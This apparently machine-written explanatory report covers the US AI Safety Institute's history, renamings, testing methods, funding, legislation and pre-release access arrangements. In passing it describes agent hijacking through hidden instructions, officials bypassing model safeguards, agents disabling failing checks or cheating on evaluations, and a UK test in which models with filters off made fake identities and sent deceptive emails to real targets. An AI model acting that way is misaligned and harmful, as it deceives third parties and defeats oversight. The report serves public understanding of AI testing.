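# The US AI Safety Institute: Its Mission, Its Testing of Advanced AI, and How Testing Could Support Regulatory Approval

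## What the institute is and what it means to test an AI system

The US AI Safety Institute is a federal office that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as AISI and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was CAISSI, after President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk, and assesses both American and foreign systems.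 It has never had the power to approve or forbid a model, so developers can release models without its involvement.

### NIST and the force of its guidelines

NIST measures things and helps write standards. It began testing what would now count as AI in the late 1960s, long before the institute existed, starting with automated systems for identifying fingerprints. Since then, according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, it has run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, mostly to find out how accurate they are and how well they work when conditions change. NIST does not regulate, and companies can choose whether to follow its guidelines.

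That changes once someone with legal authority adopts the document. Computer security is the clearest case. Section 278g-3 of Title 15 of the US Code requires NIST to write minimum security requirements for federal information systems. Another law, together with White House budget office policy, obliges agencies to follow them. NIST explained in 2008 that agencies had a year to bring existing systems into line and no grace period for systems still under development, while national security systems were exempt. NIST's other security reports were not binding unless the budget office made them so.

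Regulators can get the same effect by citing a NIST publication in a regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations cites NIST publications ranging from computer security documents to handbooks on weights and measures, and NIST keeps a list of these citations. Federal contracts also require contractors that store certain sensitive government data to meet NIST's security requirements. In all these cases, the obligation comes from the law, regulation or contract, and NIST only supplies the text.

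By July 2026, no federal law had done this for the testing of advanced AI models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) described the federal approach as resting largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, and listed mandatory testing among the things Congress might consider. The main presidential order on the subject, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), keeps the approach voluntary. Developers can offer the government up to 30 days of early access to a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, in consultation with NIST's director. Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance,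 or permitting requirement" for new models.

The government has other ways to stop a model, and in June 2026 it used one. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported that the AI company Anthropic was disabling two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers because the government had put export controls on them. By 1 July the Commerce Department had allowed Anthropic to switch them back on, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The department, which is the institute's parent, in effect halted the two models using export-control powers that the institute does not hold.

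### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST groups these four activities under the abbreviation TEVV. Its *Outline* (2025), the plan for a future standard on testing AI, gives each term a working definition. People often use the terms interchangeably, but the differences affect what the institute can conclude about a model.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a coding agent. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A coding agent reads files, writes programs and runs them. The hospital needs one to repair the small programs that transfer laboratory results to patients' records, because those programs tend to break when a supplier updates its software.

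*Evaluation*, the broad term, means determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. The evaluator defines and documents both the criteria and the method. The hospital evaluates when it compares agents from three suppliers on price, the quality of their repairs, and what its own technicians think after a week with each.

*Testing* is a strict method of evaluation that measures something by a procedure others could repeat. The hospital might collect 200 broken programs, give every agent an hour to repair each one in a copy of the records system, and count how many repairs deliver the right result to the right patient. Interviewing the technicians is also evaluation, but it isn't testing in NIST's sense.

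*Verification* asks whether the product meets its specification. Suppose the contract requires the agent to change no file outside one folder, to log every change, and to repair at least 90 percent of faults of a certain type. Someone can check those requirements while knowing very little about hospitals. A test can determine whether the agent meets the 90 percent requirement, but inspecting the access settings may be a better way to check the folder restriction.

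*Validation* means checking whether the product meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST points out that this takes insight into the system's user, which verification does not. An agent could satisfy every line of the contract and still be wrong for this hospital. For example, its repairs might be so hard to read that the night shift approves them unread, or it might deliver a result in a different unit from the one doctors expect because the contract doesn't specify units. Conversely, an agent that repairs 87 percent of the faults fails verification but might still serve the hospital well.

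Verification and validation are purposes that an evaluation can have, and testing is one way to carry it out. The order of the letters is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests a sequence of four steps.

These definitions fit the hospital better than they fit the institute. The institute mostly tests frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A frontier model has no single customer who wrote a specification and no single use to validate it for. NIST notes in the outline that the developer knows the model but probably not what resellers and end users will do with it, while the end user knows the need but lacks the developer's technical insight. Under NIST's definitions, measuring a frontier model's hacking ability is evaluation, often by testing, and it becomes verification only when someone has set a requirement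 about hacking ability. An approval decision, without which a model may not lawfully be released or used for some purpose, would need such a requirement.

The definitions may still change. NIST plans to turn the outline into a "zero draft", a thorough first proposal for the private committees that write standards. The draft would go to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards, and NIST would then have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor. NIST took comments on the outline until September 2025. In May 2026, a group of outside organizations working with NIST was due to have a task group for the zero draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed the testing document as an outline, though a companion draft on documentation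 had come out that month. A week later, NIST published a separate proposal, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for an organization to put together an assessment for its own needs. The first topic on which NIST asked for comments was how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

### Why the results are likelihoods

For some software, engineers can go beyond testing and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. NIST states in the outline that formal verification of large models "is not generally achievable". A large model's behaviour depends on an enormous quantity of learned numbers, and nobody can read them like a program to see why a given input leads to a given output. The training data may also be unavailable or too extensive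 to review. Evaluators therefore have to run the model many times and count the outcomes, so results, in NIST's words, "will often reveal tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures".

Suppose the hospital's agent never strays outside its folder in 300 independent trial runs. The usual rule of thumb for an event that never occurred is to divide three by the number of runs, which here puts the upper limit on the rate of straying at about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the hospital then uses the agent for a thousand repairs a month, the clean test record is compatible with about ten forbidden edits a month. Lowering the limit to one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 clean runs.

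Even that limit holds only if the trial runs resemble the real work. NIST warns that probabilistic findings need samples that allow for generalization, and that a system that works well in an evaluation may not perform similarly once people interact with it differently. Each added component also multiplies the number of situations worth testing, while time and budgets remain limited. NIST treats evaluation results in general as time-bound, and those for AI systems more so than most, because the systems' surroundings change and some of the systems change as well. For example, an agent's score from March may not reliably predict its performance in October if the supplier has since replaced the model inside it.

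It also matters whether a test covers only the model or the whole system. NIST gives the example of an organization that sets out to assess the security of its system but examines only the model. Its findings would leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they would not reflect the system's security. In the hospital, testing the whole system can work in the buyer's favour. If the operating system blocks the agent from writing outside its folder, the limit holds whatever the model tries, as long as the operating system is sound and nobody has given the agent another way in. That is much stronger assurance than 300 clean runs, and a test of the model alone would not reveal it.

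NIST says that TEVV methods may never fully address heavily debated issues, such as some questions about ethical behaviour.

### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

Much of the testing in this field uses benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can use it to compare models. The hospital's 200 broken programs are a small, private benchmark. Benchmarking is less mature than tables of scores can make it seem. In early 2026 the institute was still collecting comments on a draft of preliminary, voluntary practices for running benchmarks automatically, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

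In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make the system fail, and change their approach as they learn what works. *AI Red Teaming*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, describes red-teaming as one component of TEVV, and TEVV of AI as part of TEVV for software generally. NIST complains in its outline that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses in AI and with other fields, so it helps to know who attacked the system, for how long and with what access to the model. Unlike a benchmark, which gives a rate, red-teaming mostly gives examples, which can show that a failure is possible without showing how common it is.

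Either method can test what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a model's capabilities, such as training it to refuse some requests or filtering its answers. Reports of test results sometimes fail to distinguish these three questions, so readers may mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A capability test measures what a system can do, such as whether the hospital's agent could break into the hospital's network if someone told it to. If the agent refuses when evaluators ask, they learn something about its safeguards but almost nothing about its ability. Developers therefore often give the institute models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explained in May 2026. The institute does part of this work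 as pre-deployment testing, before the developer releases the model to the public or to customers. By that date, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Tendency is what the agent does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. It might switch off a failing check so that a repair appears to work, or copy patient data somewhere convenient. An agent's capability does not determine whether it does these things. The institute's search for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign systems is partly a test of tendency. Backdoors are harder to find because someone has hidden them on purpose, so they appear only under conditions the evaluators may not think to create.

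To test safeguards, evaluators act as attackers and try to get the harmful help that the developer meant to block. The export controls of June 2026 seem to have resulted from a finding of this kind. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's models.

How much a test result proves depends on whether the test examines a model's capabilities, safeguards or tendencies. A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but one that fails may have it too, because the evaluators may not have drawn out its full ability. A single working bypass proves that a safeguard can be beaten, but a week without one shows only that these attackers did not find one in that time. Tests of tendencies rarely give even that much certainty in either direction, because they measure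 how often a model behaves a certain way in the situations evaluators thought to set up, and an agent in daily use will meet others.

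## The mission, the three strategic goals and how the mandate changed

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) explained that the Commerce Department created the institute to support the tasks the order gave the department. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in early November at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, according to *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview by the think tank CSIS with Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director.

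A president and a commerce secretary set up the institute without an act of Congress, so their successors could rename, redirect or close it. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute survived, but his commerce secretary renamed it that June and gave it different tasks.

### The strategy of May 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the institute's strategy on 21 May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul. The institute's mission was to "define and advance the science of AI safety". The Commerce Department's announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, gives two principles behind that mission, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science.

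Raimondo defended the first principle by saying that "safety fosters innovation". Presumably she meant that hospitals and banks won't give real work to systems they can't trust, so developers who neglect safety will lose customers. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less so for harms to other people, because a model that helps a stranger plan an attack may still suit its paying customers. Such harms are a better reason for a government to do its own testing.

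The second principle is about evidence. A developer's claim that its model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon means little unless someone knows how to measure that help. The strategy listed gaps in the field that made such claims hard to check. There were no standard metrics for frontier models, so two developers' reports on the same danger might not be comparable. Methods of testing and validation (the TEVV of the previous section) were underdeveloped. Governments and researchers also did little to coordinate, within the United States or between countries.

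The strategy cited aviation and drug development as precedents. Both fields have a long record of careful testing, but they also have regulators with the power to refuse approval, which the institute lacked. An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, and a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Much of the tests' influence comes from that power. The strategy mentioned informing legislation but claimed no power to approve or block a model.

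### The three goals

The first goal was to advance the science of AI safety. The institute would carry out and coordinate technical research, and test advanced models and systems for "potential and emerging risks". So the strategy treated testing as research. A bad result would add to what people knew about a model, and its developer would make any decision about the model.

Next, the institute would "articulate, demonstrate, and disseminate the practices of AI safety". This meant writing guidelines on how to evaluate models and on mitigations, which are measures that reduce risk. The guidelines would be voluntary, like NIST's others.

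The last goal was to support "institutions, communities, and coordination around AI safety". The institute's small staff couldn't test every model or train every tester, so it needed companies, universities, civil society groups and foreign governments to adopt its methods. Raimondo's plan for an international network of safety institutes was part of this goal.

The goals depend on one another. Testing guidelines depend on sound research and have no effect until people use them. What those people learn can then improve the research. The institute's work followed roughly this course on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. According to slides for a March 2026 briefing (NIST, 2026), the institute published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025 and released its improved testing code for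 others to use. It later asked the public how to secure agents, received about 400 submissions, and held a workshop on the tools agents use. Guidelines on agent security were still listed as upcoming in March 2026, fourteen months after the first experiments, and developers can release several generations of a model in that time.

### The consortium and the international network

The institute's main link to outside organizations was a consortium, which Raimondo launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard federal contract that lets an agency and private organizations do research together. The group began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium but appears as the AI Consortium in the March 2026 slides. By then it had more than 290 members, and NIST was planning to "re-envision" it. In May 2026, the standards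 body ANSI reported that NIST had expanded and renamed the consortium and was inviting new members.

The international network grew out of agreements the institute already had. The Commerce Department said that by May 2024 the institute was working with the safety institutes of Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and with the European Union's AI Office. Raimondo proposed linking these and other government-backed bodies in one scientific network. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The institute had recently opened an office in the area, partly to recruit.

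The network, too, continued under a new name after the change of president. NIST's list of institute news shows that it published key practices and open questions on measurement as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The British institute also changed its name, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, so the move away from the word "safety" was not only American. A new name is weak evidence about what a body does.

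### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI, still within NIST, in June 2025. The department's new description of the institute's purpose put serving industry first, with CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research. The 2024 strategy had also promised to work closely with industry, but alongside civil society and foreign partners, and as a way of making AI safer.

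The White House added tasks on 23 July 2025 in its AI Action Plan, a list of over 90 recommended federal actions. By NIST's count, more than 25 of them named NIST. Some continued the institute's existing work, such as developing the science of evaluation, maintaining a set of national security tests, and helping federal agencies run their own evaluations. Another recommendation was to create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

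Other tasks were more political. The plan called for research on Chinese frontier models to see how closely their answers follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. That instruction went to NIST as a whole, and the framework applies to all kinds of AI, including systems with no bearing on national security.

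By March 2026, NIST gave CAISI five focus areas:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment to support adoption of American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Of the five areas, only secure deployment is close to what the 2024 strategy meant by safety. Protecting American AI partly means stopping rivals from copying it. NIST was planning guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. None of the five areas mentions testing, but the same slides list "lead evaluations of frontier U.S. and foreign models" as a goal for the institute. Testing was still much of the institute's work, and the results now served trade and foreign policy as well.

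### Executive Order 14434 and the name CAISSI

The next change came from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). This order, Executive Order 14434, was signed by President Trump on 29 September and directs federal agencies to write "SI" instead of "AI". By the next day, NIST's general page on AI, first published in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. Within a month, the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as "recently renamed" on 28 October.

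The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence covers, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A program that suggests films would count, and so would the hospital's coding agent from the previous section. This is broader than the way AI developers mostly use the term, for a system that doesn't exist yet and would outdo the best human minds in nearly every field. When NIST writes that CAISSI will evaluate "SI capabilities", it means the same systems that CAISI evaluated in August.

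The order has little legal effect so far. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them. The order could matter more later, because it directs the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards. A narrower definition could change which systems those laws cover.

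Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Giella found that federal agencies had mostly complied with the rebrand but still mixed the two terms, sometimes on the same web page. Anyone looking for the institute's work now needs to search for both terms, because its older reports use "AI" and its newer drafts have titles such as *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

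### What the institute kept and what it lost

The table sets the mandate of 2024 beside the one on NIST's page in November 2026.

| | AISI, 2024 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define and advance the science of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | Potential and emerging risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
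| Systems to test | Advanced models and systems | American and foreign systems, with checks of foreign ones for backdoors and malign influence |
| Guidelines | Evaluation and the reduction of risks | Measuring and improving security |
| Work abroad | A scientific network of safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and securing US dominance of standards |

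Both columns include testing, voluntary guidelines and cooperation with developers. The 2026 list of tasks does not contain the word "safety" and no longer includes individual rights. The new tasks are to compare American systems with foreign ones and to oppose foreign regulation.

The change from "potential and emerging" risks to "demonstrable" ones may matter most for testing. The new wording gives the institute less reason to study a danger before anyone has shown that it is real, although someone has to look for a risk before it can be demonstrated. The practical effect depends largely on how strictly the institute reads the word "demonstrable". The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons only as examples, and the institute has published research on other subjects, such as agents that cheat on evaluations.

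People who welcomed the renaming disagreed about how much it had changed the institute. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the institute to have more money and authority. In the group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), he called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He pointed to CAISI's focus on model evaluation, security vulnerabilities, and the risks of both American and foreign models. Carson had a reason to stress continuity, since it is easier to ask Congress to fund an office that both parties support.

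Kratsios described the same event as a replacement and saw the narrower mandate as an improvement. At a House hearing in January 2026, he celebrated the decision to replace the former safety institute with CAISI and the order to revise NIST's risk framework, according to Roll Call (2026). He also objected to "blanket restrictions" on developing and using AI, and said that people who misuse it should be held accountable instead.

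Carson made his statement in the week of the renaming, before the Action Plan and the five focus areas. He has turned out to be largely right about the testing. After the renaming, the institute kept testing models jointly with UK AISI, as it had in 2024, and continued its research on agent hijacking. It also still leads TRAINS, a task force set up in November 2024 in which specialists from the security, energy and health agencies help test models for national security risks.

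Kratsios's account of the tests' purpose fits the documents better. Suppose the hospital's agent starts sending laboratory results to the wrong patients. In 2024 the institute's stated concerns would have covered this as a risk to public safety. It is hard to fit among the national security risks of 2026 unless an attacker caused it. The institute still has plans for healthcare. NIST's slides describe roundtables on what keeps hospitals, schools and financial firms from adopting AI, which are meant to produce a list of CAISI evaluation projects "to lower barriers". An evaluation designed to get hospitals to adopt AI might still catch the misdirected results, but finding harm would no longer be its main purpose.

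### Money and staff

Congress set the institute's funding for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, in a statement attached to the spending law. The statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" was to expand that work through CAISI. Under the law, the statement applies to how agencies allocate the money (Congressional Record, 2026).

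The $55 million is a minimum for NIST, while the $10 million is a maximum for this part of the institute's work, so the terms allowed NIST to spend less on it. Because the money was for expansion, the institute may also have drawn on other NIST funds beyond the $10 million. The $10 million was a small share of the $1.85 billion that NIST received in total.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort to put the institute into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, about ten times the 2026 maximum. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported his estimate from the January hearing, where Kratsios agreed that more resources would help. In an April letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group of House members asked the committee that writes the spending bills to fully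 fund NIST's AI work for fiscal 2027.

Hiring has been a problem too. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. The institute's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman was also the official whom the National Security Agency must consult on covered frontier models.

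### Bills to put the institute into law

A statute would make the institute harder to abolish or redirect, because a commerce secretary can't repeal one. The idea has support in both parties. Obernolte told the January hearing that a House task force he led with Lieu had called for a stronger science of AI evaluation in December 2024, when the institute was still called AISI. He wanted to give CAISI a basis in law to carry on that work.

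The House Science Committee unanimously approved one of his bills, H.R. 9363, in June 2026. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he would support a higher figure. The committee's record of the session lists an amendment to raise the annual amount to $100 million, which Obernolte appears to have offered and then withdrawn.

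The committee also appears to have widened the institute's tasks. It voted by voice to add standards for agents, research into why models behave as they do, and a study of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. That last subject is closer to the "emerging risks" of 2024 than to anything on NIST's present list. The sponsor of an amendment on assessing AI's risks to children withdrew it.

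*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft published in the same month, would establish CAISI as part of a broader law on frontier AI. According to a summary by the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, which matches Obernolte's estimate. But it would also override some state laws on AI, and opposition to that part could keep the rest from passing.

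Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill in February 2026 that would create a center at NIST, a consortium and a program of shared testing facilities. Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation, records no progress since then. The bill would let NIST keep hiring critical technical experts under special rules until 2035, which might help it recruit. It would also give the institute a permanent legal basis but no power over developers, because the standards and testing would remain voluntary.

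## Getting access to a model before its release

The institute has no power to demand an unreleased model, so it can test one only if the developer agrees. The two sides must then decide who may see the model, which version the testers get, how they connect to it, how long they have, and what happens to the findings. A bad choice on any of these can make the results much less useful, even if the tests are good.

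### From agreement to findings

The process starts with a written agreement, ideally one that also covers future models, because a developer in a hurry to release a model is unlikely to wait for lawyers to negotiate a new agreement. Confidentiality terms protect the developer, since anyone who stole an unreleased model's parameters would have the model itself, and even a leaked test score could help a competitor. They also protect the government's test questions. If a developer trained a model on those questions, deliberately or by accident, the score would be a poor measure of the model's abilities.

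The developer then supplies a version of the model. During training, developers save copies called checkpoints, and they may keep adjusting the model until shortly before release. Testers can use the model over a network while it stays on the developer's computers, or the developer can install a copy somewhere the government controls. When the testing period ends, the testers tell the developer what they found. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of its agreements, so a developer that learns of a problem can fix it or release the model anyway.

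### The developer agreements

According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated both. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST said that day that the revised terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

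NIST described the terms only in outline. They cover evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research. They also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other government agencies can take part. Those agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS task force.

The same announcement is the original source for the figure of more than 40 completed evaluations. This figure is a poor guide to how many models the institute has tested before release. NIST gave it right after a sentence about work both before and after release, so the 40 probably include tests of models already on the market. One model could also account for several evaluations.

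### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 created a second route to unreleased models. Security agencies mostly control this route, and it concerns only hacking. In Section 3, the White House gave three officials 60 days to set it up: the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

They first had to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), took "maintain" to mean that officials would update the process as models improve. Cooley also contrasted the classified process with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

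The NSA's director decides which models are over the threshold. Another law firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stressed that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Developers have no right to refuse the assessment, and the government shares the results with them only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, complained that the NSA decides by a benchmark "you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. He is right about the designation, but the developer still has some control before release, because the NSA can hardly run its benchmark until it can use the model, which it can do once the model is on sale.

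In the voluntary part, a developer can first ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order provides for protecting the developer's secrets during this time, including from leaks by insiders. The public may get the model later than the trusted partners do.

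The order provides for trusted partners to make critical infrastructure more secure. An earlier section directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital with early access could use the model to find weaknesses in its records system before attackers could use the model too.

NIST has a small role in this process. The three leaders must consult the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, and other officials on the benchmark and the voluntary framework. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described the NSA as also consulting NIST about designating models. For that step, however, the order lists the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defense officials,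 but not NIST.

The order doesn't mention the institute, whose agreements with developers continue separately and cover more kinds of risk. Under an agreement, the institute could test a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, even though that model would fall below the order's threshold. Institute staff may also contribute to the classified work, since NIST lists the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies among the institute's partners in developing evaluation methods.

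### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 3 August, a White House official said that the administration had finalized the tests, but didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Most public information about its contents comes from unnamed people who knew about the briefings, so it is less certain than the text of the order.

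*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly applies to closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. Nolan's source said neither of the last two conditions was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review together. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and "employees", which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff, would have limited use of it. If Nolan is right, the review would be a real burden on developers, which often want to use a new model in their own work before they sell it.

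Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that some people in the industry thought officials had given them little guidance. Others attributed this to the framework being deliberately unfinished, since it would change with the technology.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

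Even so, the government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government began clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework and continued afterwards. It withheld the partners' names on the grounds that they derive from confidential customer lists. That suggests developers propose partners from among their own customers, which would favour organizations that already buy from the largest AI companies.

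No revised framework was public by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even the original remained unpublished. The government's list contains only the July version, but Protect Democracy had asked for the text completed by 1 August, so a search for that text might not have found a later version. Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could find it harder to test unreleased models jointly with UK AISI.

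### An early version or the one for release

Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to act on the results. If testers find that a model can break into networks unaided, the developer can still change the model's training, build stronger safeguards or tighten its own security before release. But later training may change the model's abilities, so a reassuring result can be out of date by the time the model is released.

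Testing the release candidate, the version the developer intends to launch, largely avoids that problem. But by then the developer may have set a launch date and made promises to customers, which makes a bad result expensive. Under the August framework, officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

The release candidate is a better choice than an earlier checkpoint for a test that will inform a release decision, because the result has to describe the model the developer releases. However, testing the candidate comes too late to give an early warning. A developer could offer a checkpoint for a longer test and then the candidate for a short check, although this would take more of the testers' time.

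### With safeguards or without

Testers using an ordinary interface get roughly the same access as a customer. They send requests and receive answers, with any filters left on. This suits tests of the finished product, but tests of dangerous capabilities call for the versions with reduced safeguards that developers often give the institute.

Removing the safeguards is itself risky, because it gives testers a more dangerous system than any customer will have. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key filters against hacking turned off. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours but doesn't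 fully understand why the models turned to real targets, so the missing filters may not be the reason. It has begun building new network controls and live monitoring. A developer has good reason to ask about such precautions before handing over a model without safeguards.

### Classified or open testing

In a classified test, the government can use knowledge it can't share, such as details of weapons or of software flaws that only its own specialists have found. Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of the models' training data. But outsiders can't check a classified result, and the developer may learn that its model crossed a threshold without learning which tasks were responsible, which makes the problem harder to fix. Other researchers can repeat an open test and find mistakes in it, but developers can also prepare for it, and some questions are too dangerous to publish.

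Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". That seems right, because knowing who runs a hacking test, how long it takes and how to dispute the result gives a developer no unfair advantage on it. The government argued in a letter to Protect Democracy that disclosure could gravely damage national security, Bot Mutiny reported. That is easy to believe about the test questions, but harder to believe about every line of a seven-page description of a voluntary program.

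### Testing when neither side will share

Sometimes the model and the test data are both too sensitive to hand over. In March 2026 the institute signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this problem, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). The software includes PySyft, which lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing it, as ExecutiveGov explained.

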